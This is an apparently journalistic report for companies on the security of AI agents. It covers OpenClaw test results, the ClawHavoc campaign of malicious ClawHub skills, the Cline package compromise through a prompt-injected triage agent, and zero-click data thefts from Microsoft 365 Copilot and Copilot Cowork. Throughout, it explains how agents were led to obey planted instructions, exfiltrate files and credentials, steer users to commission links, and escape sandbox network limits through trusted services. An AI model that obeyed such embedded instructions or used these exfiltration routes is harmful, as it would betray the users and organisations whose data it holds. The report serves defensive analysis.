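|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad features and ease of use | 16 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container, from Nvidia | 11 | 0 |
| IronClaw | A rewrite with security as the main goal | 7 | 4 |
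| Nanobot | As little code as possible | 7 | 1 |

NemoClaw still failed 11 tests, but it blocked attempts to change the agent's own code, alter its configuration or collect stored credentials. These attacks are among the most important for a company to stop, because an attacker can use them to get from the agent to everything else on the machine. All four agents allowed one user to extract another user's session data and would send messages that their owner had not authorised.

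These results describe how OpenClaw behaves when nobody hardens it. Some of the attacks need a second user, so they would not work on an agent that only one person can message. Stricter settings would also have helped, though Pirch and colleagues reply that choosing them takes expert knowledge that ordinary users lack. The main tests used an openly available Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw tests with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most of the attacks still worked, though some needed rewording, so a better-known model would probably not have protected OpenClaw. The tests predate version 2.0, but The Register noted that the new version still leaves the sandbox off by default.

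### An agent with the employee's logins

When the sales manager's agent sends the revised quote, the mail server records that the sales manager sent it. The customer database and the calendar also show her account taking actions she is permitted to take. This makes shadow use of an agent harder to notice than shadow use of a chatbot. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot at least visits an unfamiliar website, while an agent can work entirely inside services the company already uses, through the employee's own account.

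An agent set up by the company can have its own account, with narrower rights and its own entries in the log. An employee who brings her own agent usually can't create such an account, so she lets the agent use hers. The agent then gets the permissions she has accumulated over the years, most of which it doesn't need for sending quotes. If a customer list leaks, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the employee copied it, the agent copied it by mistake, or a stranger made the agent copy it. If she leaves the company, her agent may keep checking her work email until someone cancels its access.

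Oasis described OpenClaw as part of a growing category of "shadow AI" that developers adopt without the IT department's knowledge, often with broad access to credentials (Security Boulevard, *Latest OpenClaw Flaw Can Let Malicious Websites Hijack Local AI Agents*, 2026). Oasis sells security products and benefits from concern about shadow AI, but Token Security's 22% figure suggests that the practice is real.

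OpenClaw normally runs as an ordinary program, so on a company laptop, endpoint detection software can find it and observe the commands it starts. Security teams lack this visibility with Cowork, and they lose it with OpenClaw if the employee uses another machine. OpenClaw's announcement suggests running it on a laptop, a home server or a rented server. If it ran on either kind of server, the company would see only a login from an unfamiliar address. The company could refuse logins from devices it does not manage, but this would stop some legitimate work from home along with many private agents.

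The set-up program in version 2.0 searches the computer for AI services the user has already signed in to, including Codex, ChatGPT and Claude, and can reuse them. This saves the user some trouble, but a company that gives its staff Claude accounts could end up paying for the model behind an agent it has never approved.

### Bans and commercial versions

In March 2026, Chinese authorities moved to stop government agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers. Their reasons included data leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it.

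Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing an OpenClaw-based desktop product called ClawPilot. Nvidia had released NemoClaw in March. Large technology companies evidently thought that people wanted this kind of assistant but that the original was too risky to give them unchanged.

A company can enforce a ban on OpenClaw on office computers because it controls those machines and can search them. The ban doesn't stop an employee from running OpenClaw on a home computer that has access to a work mailbox. It may also lead the most enthusiastic users to hide their use, and their agents are likely to have the most access. A company that bans OpenClaw therefore still has to restrict which programs and devices can log in to its accounts, which will be easier if it offers staff an approved agent.

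### The case for running it yourself

The announcement of the new name included the slogan "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The slogan has a good argument behind it, because files, memory and keys stay on hardware the user controls, and the user can inspect the code, choose the model and disconnect the machine. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes control over data and the ability to trace past activity as design aims. By contrast, individual Cowork customers have been unable to run new tasks on their own computers since October. For someone whose records must stay on the premises, a self-hosted agent may be the only kind they can use.

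How much stays private depends on where the model runs. If it runs at OpenAI or Anthropic, every document the agent reads is sent there as part of the prompt, even in OpenClaw's incognito mode, according to Help Net Security. Version 2.0 can also set up a model on the user's own machine, with Google's Gemma 4 as the default if there is enough memory. The text then stays on that machine, but a model small enough for an office computer is generally weaker, and OpenClaw advises users to choose strong models because prompt injection remains unsolved. Users who choose a local model for privacy may therefore be more vulnerable to attack.

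OpenClaw's log files also need protection, because Pirch and colleagues were able to alter them. A company that wants a reliable history should copy the logs to another machine as the agent writes them.

A careful IT department could run OpenClaw much more safely than the sales manager, by putting it on a separate computer with the sandbox switched on and giving it its own accounts. It could also limit OpenClaw to one team, because the developers describe version 2.0 as ready for a single operator or team and warn that its controls for sharing a session are not a security boundary. Everyone who shares an agent should therefore already be allowed to see everything it can access. A company that wants built-in isolation could use NemoClaw, or NanoClaw, an alternative that runs agents in containers.

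For people without an IT department, the project's advice is to start with the least access that works. The sales manager could first let the agent read her calendar, then let it draft quotes for her to send, and give it access to the customer database later, if at all. Restricting access this way limits what a planted instruction could do, even if she doesn't recognise it.

The advice assumes that she knows what she is granting. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned in January that the project was too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Installation used to be difficult enough to keep many such people out, but version 2.0 made it much easier. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) already describes a growing number of users without technical training. Version 2.0 gives them one fixed protection, because its set-up program will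 not expose a gateway to the network without authentication. They still have to switch on the sandbox themselves.

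## ClawHub: malicious add-ons for agents

The sales manager who put OpenClaw on her laptop may next want it to update her Google spreadsheets. She can add that ability by installing a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill there, and VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that the account only had to be more than a week old. At the start of February 2026, ClawHub listed hundreds of skills that criminals had written to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, including 17 advertised as working with Google's office applications.

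The registry soon became too large for anyone to check by hand. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports fewer than 2,000 skills in January. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counts 33,399 on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June. The number of new skills per month peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that by May. The total reached 68,096 in mid-July.

### How a skill reaches the agent

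Besides its instructions and any scripts, a skill has a short description of what it does and when to use it, according to Wang and colleagues. When the sales manager asks for an updated spreadsheet, OpenClaw looks through the descriptions of its installed skills and picks one that fits. It reads that skill's instructions only after picking it, and runs a script if they call for one. This delay keeps the prompt short, so an agent can have many skills installed, but the harmful part of a skill may stay unread until the agent picks that skill for a task.

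The sales manager doesn't have to pick the skill herself. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was "Find Skills", which lets an agent search the registry and add new skills as needed. This is convenient for someone who has never heard of ClawHub, but a model then chooses which strangers' programs and instructions to install, and she may never find out.

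### Harmful scripts and harmful text

A skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions, so a malicious script can read or send whatever the agent can. Koi Security (2026), a company that checks software add-ons, found two skills that appeared to search the betting site Polymarket as advertised. The attacker had hidden one line among hundreds of lines of working code, and it gave the attacker control of the computer during an ordinary search. A user who tested the skill by running a search would have seen it work, but the test itself would have given the attacker control.

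A skill's text can do harm without any malicious code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarise the user's server login keys in its reply. The skill contains only a sentence, which the agent carries out with its own tools, so a scanner that looks for dangerous code won't detect it.

Malicious skills are closely related to prompt injection, but harder to defend against. An agent has no good reason to obey a sentence in a receipt, so its developers can train it to treat receipts as data. But a skill is meant to give the agent instructions, so the agent has to judge whether each one serves the user, and some harmful instructions look reasonable. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a financial-advice skill that told agents always to use links that earned its publisher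 a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time after installation. A user who asked for the best brokerage got an advertisement that looked like the agent's own advice.

Users also approve a skill only once, usually based on its name and description. Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what people approve and what a skill does. In a December 2025 demonstration, researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill that claimed to make animated images but could download and run ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

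### The ClawHavoc campaign

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, had set up an OpenClaw agent called Alex to help with his work, and it regularly installed new skills from ClawHub. Around 1 February, he and the agent examined all 2,857 skills then in the registry. They found 341 malicious ones, and Yomtov checked every finding. Of these, 335 used almost identical methods, so Koi treated them as one campaign and named it ClawHavoc.

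The attackers gave their skills names that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools and 34 Polymarket bots. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 claimed to keep the user's software up to date. Koi's categories add up to 345, so these numbers are approximate. Many of the skills were copies of the same skill with a few random characters added to the name.

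The attackers used professional-looking documentation to present the malware as a "prerequisite", a program that had to be installed before the skill would work. They hosted the malware on other websites, so the copy of the skill on ClawHub could contain only harmless files and the installation instructions. Koi describes people following these instructions themselves, while Unit 42 describes them as addressed to the agent. Either the user or the agent could install the malware, so a model that refused to install it would not protect a user who did so by hand.

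On Macs, the program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, server login keys, files from the desktop and documents folders, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version could record what the user typed. The crypto disguises suggest the attackers mainly wanted money from individuals, but on a work laptop the same theft would include the employee's logins to company systems.

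Of the other six malicious skills, two were the Polymarket tools, three offered crypto traders a fake login program, and one claimed to report the weather. The weather skill read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside address, so it stole the agent's own credentials without installing anything.

Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal, and Secure Blink reports that within a day or two Steinberger added a way for users to report skills. Koi also published Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against its list. By 16 February, Koi had found attackers publishing fake security scanners on ClawHub, so a user looking for protection could have installed more malware.

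### Why the counts run from 49 to 1,184

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills reported |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, around 1 February | 2,857, the whole registry | 341 |
| Koi Security, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824, including the first 341 |
| Antiy CERT, early February | Every malicious skill known to have appeared | At least 1,184 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 "likely malicious" |

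Koi's two figures differ because of the date. The registry almost quadrupled in two weeks, and the attackers kept uploading.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT, gives the highest figure. VPN Central dates the figure to 5 February, eleven days before Koi's 824, so it is not higher because it was taken later. Antiy counted every malicious skill that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those its operators had already removed, while Koi started from what was online when it looked. Dividing Antiy's figure by the size of the registry on any one day therefore would not give an infection rate.

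The lowest figure comes from *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It covered about as many skills as Koi's first audit, but assessed them against a general list of security risks in language models. An auditor who knows that a certain "prerequisite" leads to malware will count every skill that mentions it, but the same text may look like an ordinary installation note to someone who examines only the skill. Some of the gap could also come from the audits using different snapshots of a registry that changed daily.

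All four counts treat each copy as a separate skill, which exaggerates the number of attackers. VPN Central attributes the 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. The counts also don't measure how many people installed the skills, which would matter most to a company judging its own exposure.

### Malicious skills, careless skills and security tools

Liu and colleagues looked for a wider range of problems. In December 2025, they collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After removing duplicates, deleted skills and unusable ones, they had 31,132 to analyse. Fixed rules and an open-source scanner picked out suspicious skills, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each one to check whether the problem was real. The system flagged 26.1% of the skills analysed.

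| Most serious problem found | Share of all skills | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, disguised code, collecting keys |
| Medium severity | 8.1% | Sending data to an outside address, searching for sensitive files |
| Low severity | 12.8% | Asking for more access than needed, accepting any future version of outside software |

To measure the error rate, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. Of the 63 that had a real problem, the system found 52, or 82.5%. It also flagged 8 that the researchers considered safe, so 86.7% of its flags were correct.

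"Correct" here means that the skill contained a risky pattern, even if its author meant no harm. About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, most of them probably caused by carelessness. For example, a developer might let a skill use any future version of an outside program. That isn't an attack, but it leaves users exposed if someone later tampers with that program.

Liu and colleagues say the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but their manual review of the 87 riskiest skills gives weaker support for this. They found clear signs of intent in 23, about a quarter. The other 64 behaved dangerously but could have been badly written. The share of clearly malicious skills among all the high-severity ones was probably lower still. However, 17.3% of the skills first collected had already disappeared, and these may have included more malware, since marketplaces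 are more likely to delete malware than badly written skills.

Legitimate security tools cause a different kind of false alarm. A skill that tests a company's defences has to look for exposed passwords, as a malicious skill might. The system flagged 67.4% of security skills in a smaller sample, but when the researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged ones, about two-thirds appeared legitimate. They lowered their estimate for security skills to 21.4%. A company that automatically blocked every flagged skill would deprive its security team of useful tools.

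Only 11.5% of skills included scripts, but these were more likely to have problems (40.6%, compared with 24.2% of skills without scripts). The system found prompt injection in just 0.7% of skills. The true share may be higher, because manipulative language is hard to detect, as the researchers note.

Wang and colleagues cite the 26% figure in their survey of OpenClaw's security. The figure is useful evidence of how carelessly people write skills, but Liu and colleagues took no data from ClawHub, which, according to Tencent, launched the following month.

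### Three scanners that disagree

In February, ClawHub began checking every published skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that the system first calculates a digital fingerprint of the skill and looks for it in VirusTotal's database, which catches exact copies of known malware. If there is no match, VirusTotal's Code Insight analyses the whole package. ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight rates as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. ITDigest quotes OpenClaw's caution that the scans are "not a silver bullet".

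Xiong and Zhang tested how well this kind of screening works. By June, ClawHub showed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a language model that reads the skill, and static analysis, which examines a skill's files without running them. All three had given a definite result for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. A company that blocked every skill flagged by at least one scanner would lose 39% of the skills, while one that blocked only those flagged by all three would block fewer than 1%.

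To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers independently judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After settling their disagreements, they flagged 69.

| Scanner | Share of problem skills it flagged | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with | Share of acceptable skills it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% | 95% |
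| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

Even among skills that all three scanners had passed, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%.

These rates apply to only 276 skills, those whose current files exactly matched an archived copy from March, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The reviewers also flagged anything that a person should look at more closely, such as a risk to privacy or money. VirusTotal mainly looks for malware, and this narrower scope partly explains its 25%. The scanners' verdicts were rarely definite. The language model, for example, labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

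ClawHub's users provide little extra help, since about 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read, 85% mentioned at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or using the network. This figure indicates how many skills need review, not how many are malicious, because even a harmless skill needs the network to update an online spreadsheet.

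Outside reviewers also have less evidence to work with, because during the study the public archive of skill files became inaccessible and ClawHub stopped displaying the text of comments.

### Testing the agent instead of the skill

Unit 42 found five harmful skills on ClawHub between February and May that the scanners had not blocked. Two imitated trading tools and used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, three months after Koi had described it. A third carried Atomic Stealer past both VirusTotal and ClawScan, ClawHub's other scanner.

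The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One was the financial adviser with the commission links. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any. A program that looks for password theft or hidden downloads would not detect either scheme, because the harm lies in who benefits from the transaction.

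OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. In June, it also began working with Nvidia to add further scans and document what each skill does. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect against such skills, including Koi's. The five examples show that the scanners could miss an attack whose method was already public, but not how common the problem is.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent would obey malicious skills. They took ten from ClawHub and ran OpenClaw with three models. Each model followed the harmful instructions in only one of the ten. The researchers' program, VeriGrey, then reworded the skills, with up to 20 runs of the agent for each skill. After the rewording, OpenClaw obeyed all ten with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

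The first result suggests that a good model stops many crude attacks that a scanner misses. The second is a worst case, because VeriGrey kept searching for wording that worked, as a determined attacker would, and newer models may resist better. A scan gives every user the same verdict on a skill, although whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the user's model.

Unit 42 recommends checking a skill's files line by line and watching for connections to addresses that its documentation doesn't mention. A company can't do that for 65,000 skills, but it could review the twenty its staff need and block the rest. It would still need egress control for those twenty, since a skill can fetch new instructions from its publisher after the review.

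### The Cline package

Avoiding unknown publishers would have stopped most of ClawHavoc, but it doesn't help when someone takes over a trusted publisher's account. That happened on 17 February to Cline, a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) confirms that an intruder used a stolen publishing key to release a new version of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw as well.

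The version stayed available for about eight hours. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

Cline traced the weakness to an AI agent it had set up in December, using Claude, to sort incoming problem reports on GitHub. The agent could run commands, and anyone could plant instructions for it by filing a report. An attacker could then reach the system that held Cline's publishing keys. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour, but deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active.

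Rizwan says the intruder delivered no malicious code and that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". The first claim rests on a file-by-file comparison with the previous version. The second understates the risk on a company laptop. A copy of OpenClaw that nobody has set up has no mailbox or passwords to misuse, but it is still an unapproved agent with a record of serious vulnerabilities, and the developer doesn't know to update it. A malware scan would probably not have flagged it, because OpenClaw is legitimate software. A security team that found it might also have blamed the developer for installing it without approval.

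Cline no longer uses permanent keys to publish on npm. Each release now carries a signed record of the source code and the automated process that produced it, so customers can check that a new version came from Cline.

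## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an agent the employer runs

An employer can avoid many of OpenClaw's problems by choosing which agent its staff use. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It is separate from GitHub Copilot, the code-completion tool. The employer buys the licences, decides who gets one and can switch the assistant off for everybody. Microsoft runs it on its own servers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that over 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. At that time it mostly answered questions and drafted text. In 2026 Microsoft added Copilot Cowork, which carries out whole tasks.

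### Files the employee did not know they could open

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the email, files and chats the employee can open, adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Microsoft says Copilot uses only information the employee already has permission to view, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*.

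In many companies, those permissions are wider than anyone intended. Suppose an HR manager once shared a folder of restructuring plans through a link that works for all staff, because two colleagues could not open it. The link may do no harm for years, since nobody else knows it exists. Then the company introduces Copilot, and an employee in another department asks it for help with next year's goals. Copilot bases its answer on the restructuring plans, which the employee has permission to read.

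A TikTok sketch told almost this story, in which an employee learns from Copilot that her job may end in February. The sketch was fiction, but Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, told Fortune that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to staff who should not have had it. He gave no count, and Zenity sells protection against such leaks. His explanation is still convincing. He said companies relied on the effort of searching to discourage curious people, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired" when they search.

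Old sharing settings also help people who mean harm. A dishonest employee, or a thief with a stolen login, can ask Copilot for salary lists without knowing where the company keeps them.

The obvious remedy is to delete old sharing links and remove people from groups they no longer need. Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole, and recommends that companies concentrate on detecting leaks and reacting quickly. Large companies can't correct every permission. But deleting a link protects a file even when nobody is monitoring for leaks, so it makes sense to start with payroll, legal and personnel files before turning Copilot on.

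### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability that let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending an employee an email. Better permissions would not have stopped it. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

The attacker needed no account at the victim's company. The email could wait unopened in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the message. Copilot then followed the email's instructions, collected sensitive details from the employee's other material, and sent them out as it displayed its answer. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything.

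Reddy and Gujral explain that several protections failed in turn. Microsoft's classifier for catching planted instructions missed a stranger's email that read like ordinary business correspondence. Copilot then put that email into the same prompt as the company's internal documents. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers recognised only some ways of writing them. The employee's browser would load content only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch material from anywhere.

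The first two failures let the attacker influence Copilot, and the other two let the data out. Aim Labs called the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning text from outside the company had led the model to use information meant only for people inside it. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

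Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection stole data from a product in real use, though the theft took place in research and researchers had demonstrated similar thefts before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. That attack also started with an email, but the victim had to click a link. EchoLeak required no click, so even a careful employee had no chance to prevent the theft.

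Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text so that the model doesn't follow instructions in it. This would probably make attacks harder, but the marks, like the ranked roles in Codex, are only more text to the model. Limiting what Copilot may retrieve based on where the rest of its material came from would be a firmer barrier. For example, if the prompt already contained a stranger's email, Copilot could exclude confidential files. This would make Copilot less useful, since employees often want to compare a customer's email with an internal document. Microsoft's patches reportedly let companies keep outside messages out of Copilot in some situations, with a similar loss of usefulness.

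### Trusted services that carried data out

Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used, but researchers found others. In 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw that could let attackers steal data from the mailbox or files of a user who clicked a malicious link. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched an outside address on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

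On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, discovered by the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an unopened email was again enough for an attack, and that the attacks could reach whatever the employee was allowed to see.

| Flaw | What the employee had to do | How the data left |
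|---|---|---|
| Copilot flaw of 2024 | Click a link | Through the link |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Use Copilot | Through an approved Microsoft service |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Click a link | Through Bing |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Use Copilot | Through Bing |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Use Copilot | Through background processing of saved files |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Use Copilot | Directly from the sandbox where Copilot runs code |

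In most of these cases, the data left through a Microsoft service that had broader network access than Copilot. Security engineers call such a service a "confused deputy" because it uses its own rights to carry out someone else's request. The theft from Claude Cowork in January relied on a similar weakness. Microsoft's products contain many services that fetch, preview, index and convert files, so the company has many such routes to check.

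The second ReLeak attack would have been especially hard for an employee to notice. If Copilot had created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, Microsoft's servers sent out confidential data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Software on the employee's laptop may therefore record nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes the same point about ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research agent in which OpenAI's servers sent out the stolen email data.

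According to Microsoft's documentation, the code sandbox allowed no network traffic in or out, but the third ReLeak attack showed that it allowed some. That flaw's severity score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two flaws. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder or Copilot Studio can use the same kind of sandbox, but nobody has confirmed that the attack works on them.

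Cato AI Labs reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no real attacks or affected customers. Its researchers had directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Criminals can automate their attempts in the same way, so it takes them less work to keep rewording an attack.

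### From answering to acting

On 9 March 2026, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which it built with Anthropic. Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* says Copilot Cowork brings the technology behind Claude Cowork into Microsoft 365 Copilot. Customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, could use it from 30 March, and it became generally available on 16 June.

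A purchasing manager could ask Cowork to find the supplier contracts that expire this quarter, list them in an Excel workbook, schedule a meeting about each one in Outlook and send the agenda to colleagues in Teams. Cowork draws up a plan, carries it out over minutes or hours, and shows its progress so she can redirect or stop it. Some early customers gave it larger jobs. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, one team used it to compare nearly 4,000 files across two versions of a product, a job that would otherwise have taken weeks.

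Microsoft also says that more than half of the Fortune 500 used Cowork after three months of preview. This figure, like Token Security's for OpenClaw, counts companies, not employees.

Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud, so it can continue after the manager closes her laptop. The first version of Claude Cowork ran on the user's own computer. In June, Microsoft's Cowork used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 models, and Frontier customers could also choose OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They could also let Cowork browse the web through Edge on their own computer, under the company's existing browser rules. Plugins connect Cowork to outside services such as Miro and monday.com.

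Cowork has the permissions of the person using it. When the purchasing manager uses it, it can read her mailbox, her shared folders and the data her plugins connect to. This includes files she can open only because of an old sharing mistake. The original Copilot could at worst reveal those files in an answer, but Cowork can also edit them, move them or attach them to an email.

Microsoft's main safeguard for this is user approval. Its notice to administrators, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), says Cowork must ask before it sends an email or Teams message, schedules or declines a meeting, or edits or moves a file. An office worker can judge whether an email should go to a customer, but a task with thirty emails produces thirty requests, and the worker may start approving them without checking.

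### Two flaws in Copilot Cowork

During the preview, Cowork could email its own user without asking, an exception to the rule about sending messages. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described on 26 May how these messages could contain images stored on outside websites. When the user opened a message, the request for an image could carry data to an attacker. That data could include links for downloading files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, without a login, so the attacker might get whole files.

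A message's content could make it risky even if it wasn't addressed to another person, because displaying the message could contact an outsider. Microsoft had treated only messages addressed to other people as risky.

The second flaw affected the finished product. On 24 June, eight days after general availability, PromptArmor reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* that an attacker could get around the network restrictions on Cowork's sandbox. It demonstrated this with a skill that a user had found online. The skill compared two documents and produced a report, as advertised, but one of its scripts also contacted the attacker.

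The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. A service outside it moved files in and out, and this service would fetch an address supplied by code in the sandbox. The attacker could use the service to send in commands and get the results back, another case of a confused deputy. The commands could read Outlook messages, SharePoint files, plugin data and earlier chats, since Cowork had access to all of these on the user's behalf.

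Pressing the stop button ended the agent's current turn but not the attack, because programs the agent had started could keep running in the background. Microsoft had told customers that users could stop Cowork at any time, which most people would take to mean that everything stops.

On 19 August, eight weeks after the report, Microsoft confirmed that it had dealt with the problem. PromptArmor showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rate and reported no victims. A planted instruction that led Cowork to run the attacker's code would have had the same effect as a malicious skill, so banning skills from the internet would have reduced a company's risk during those eight weeks but not eliminated it.

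### What administrators can control

Cowork is off by default in the generally available version, and administrators decide who may use it. During the preview, Microsoft turned it on by default for eligible customers outside the European Union but left it off within the EU because of its rules on keeping data there. Having Cowork off by default gives the security team time to clean up permissions and choose a small first group of users. OpenAI's dots, by contrast, are on by default for Enterprise customers.

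Administrators can also set spending limits for the whole company, a group or a single user. Customers pay for Cowork by use, at one US cent per "Copilot Credit" on the basic plan. A task costs more when it uses models and tools more, retrieves more material or runs longer. A spending limit would stop an agent that repeats a pointless task all night, but it does little against theft, because copying one contract costs almost nothing.

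Sensitivity labels protect the data more directly. A company can label a document "Confidential", for example, and attach rules about who may open or copy it. Microsoft says Cowork carries labels over to what it produces, so a spreadsheet based on confidential contracts should be labeled "Confidential" too. If the purchasing manager later shares the spreadsheet, the label's restrictions still apply.

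Labels help only when someone has applied them and the software enforces them. People Matters reports that a bug let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite the company's data protection policies. Microsoft has fixed the bug. When Cowork became generally available, data loss prevention, which checks for confidential material and can block its use or transfer, was still "coming soon". Customers who let Cowork handle labelled data in June therefore lacked one of the main tools for enforcing their rules on it.

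The audit log was available from the start, along with tools for legal searches and for detecting suspicious behaviour by staff. This was more than Anthropic offered for Claude Cowork in June.

A large company may run many agents besides Cowork. Departments can build their own with Copilot Studio or buy them from other suppliers. Microsoft created Agent 365 to manage these agents. It describes the product as a "control plane", meaning one place where administrators can list agents, monitor them and set rules for them. Agent 365 extends the tools companies already use for employees' accounts, security alerts and data protection. In March, Microsoft planned to release it on 1 May, priced at $15 per user per month on its own or included in a $99 package.

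Microsoft's launch announcement says Agent 365 covers "every agent across the organization", but this is the company's own description, not a test result. An agent on an employee's home computer, logged in as the employee, would be particularly hard to include, so Agent 365's list of agents is not proof that a company has no shadow use.

### Whose account the agent uses

To govern an agent, a company needs to know which account the agent uses. Copilot Cowork runs with its user's permissions. Other agents can have their own identities through Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins. Hackread's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Flaw Enabled Tenant Takeover via Privilege Escalation* explains that this identity lets an agent log in and open resources much as a human user would.

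Suppose the purchasing department has an agent that checks invoices. The two arrangements would generally have these consequences:

| | Agent borrows the manager's permissions | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything the manager can open | Only what the company has granted the agent |
| Logs | Actions may appear under the manager's name, unless the software also marks them as the agent's | Actions appear under the agent's name |
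| Stopping it | Withdraw the agent's access for that user; blocking her account would stop her own work as well | Disable the agent's identity; the manager can carry on working |
| When the manager leaves | Closing her account should end the agent's access | The agent may keep working until somebody disables it |

An agent that uses the employee's own permissions is easier to manage at first, because the company does not have to decide what access each agent needs. It also cannot show the employee a file that the employee could not open. An agent with a separate identity, however, needs an owner who will notice when the agent is no longer needed.

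Microsoft's audit records of prompts, responses and files in Cowork should help an investigator distinguish the agent's work from the manager's. They may help less in an attack like the one PromptArmor demonstrated, where the attacker's commands went straight from the sandbox to Cowork's tools, so a record of the conversation might show only a request to compare two documents.

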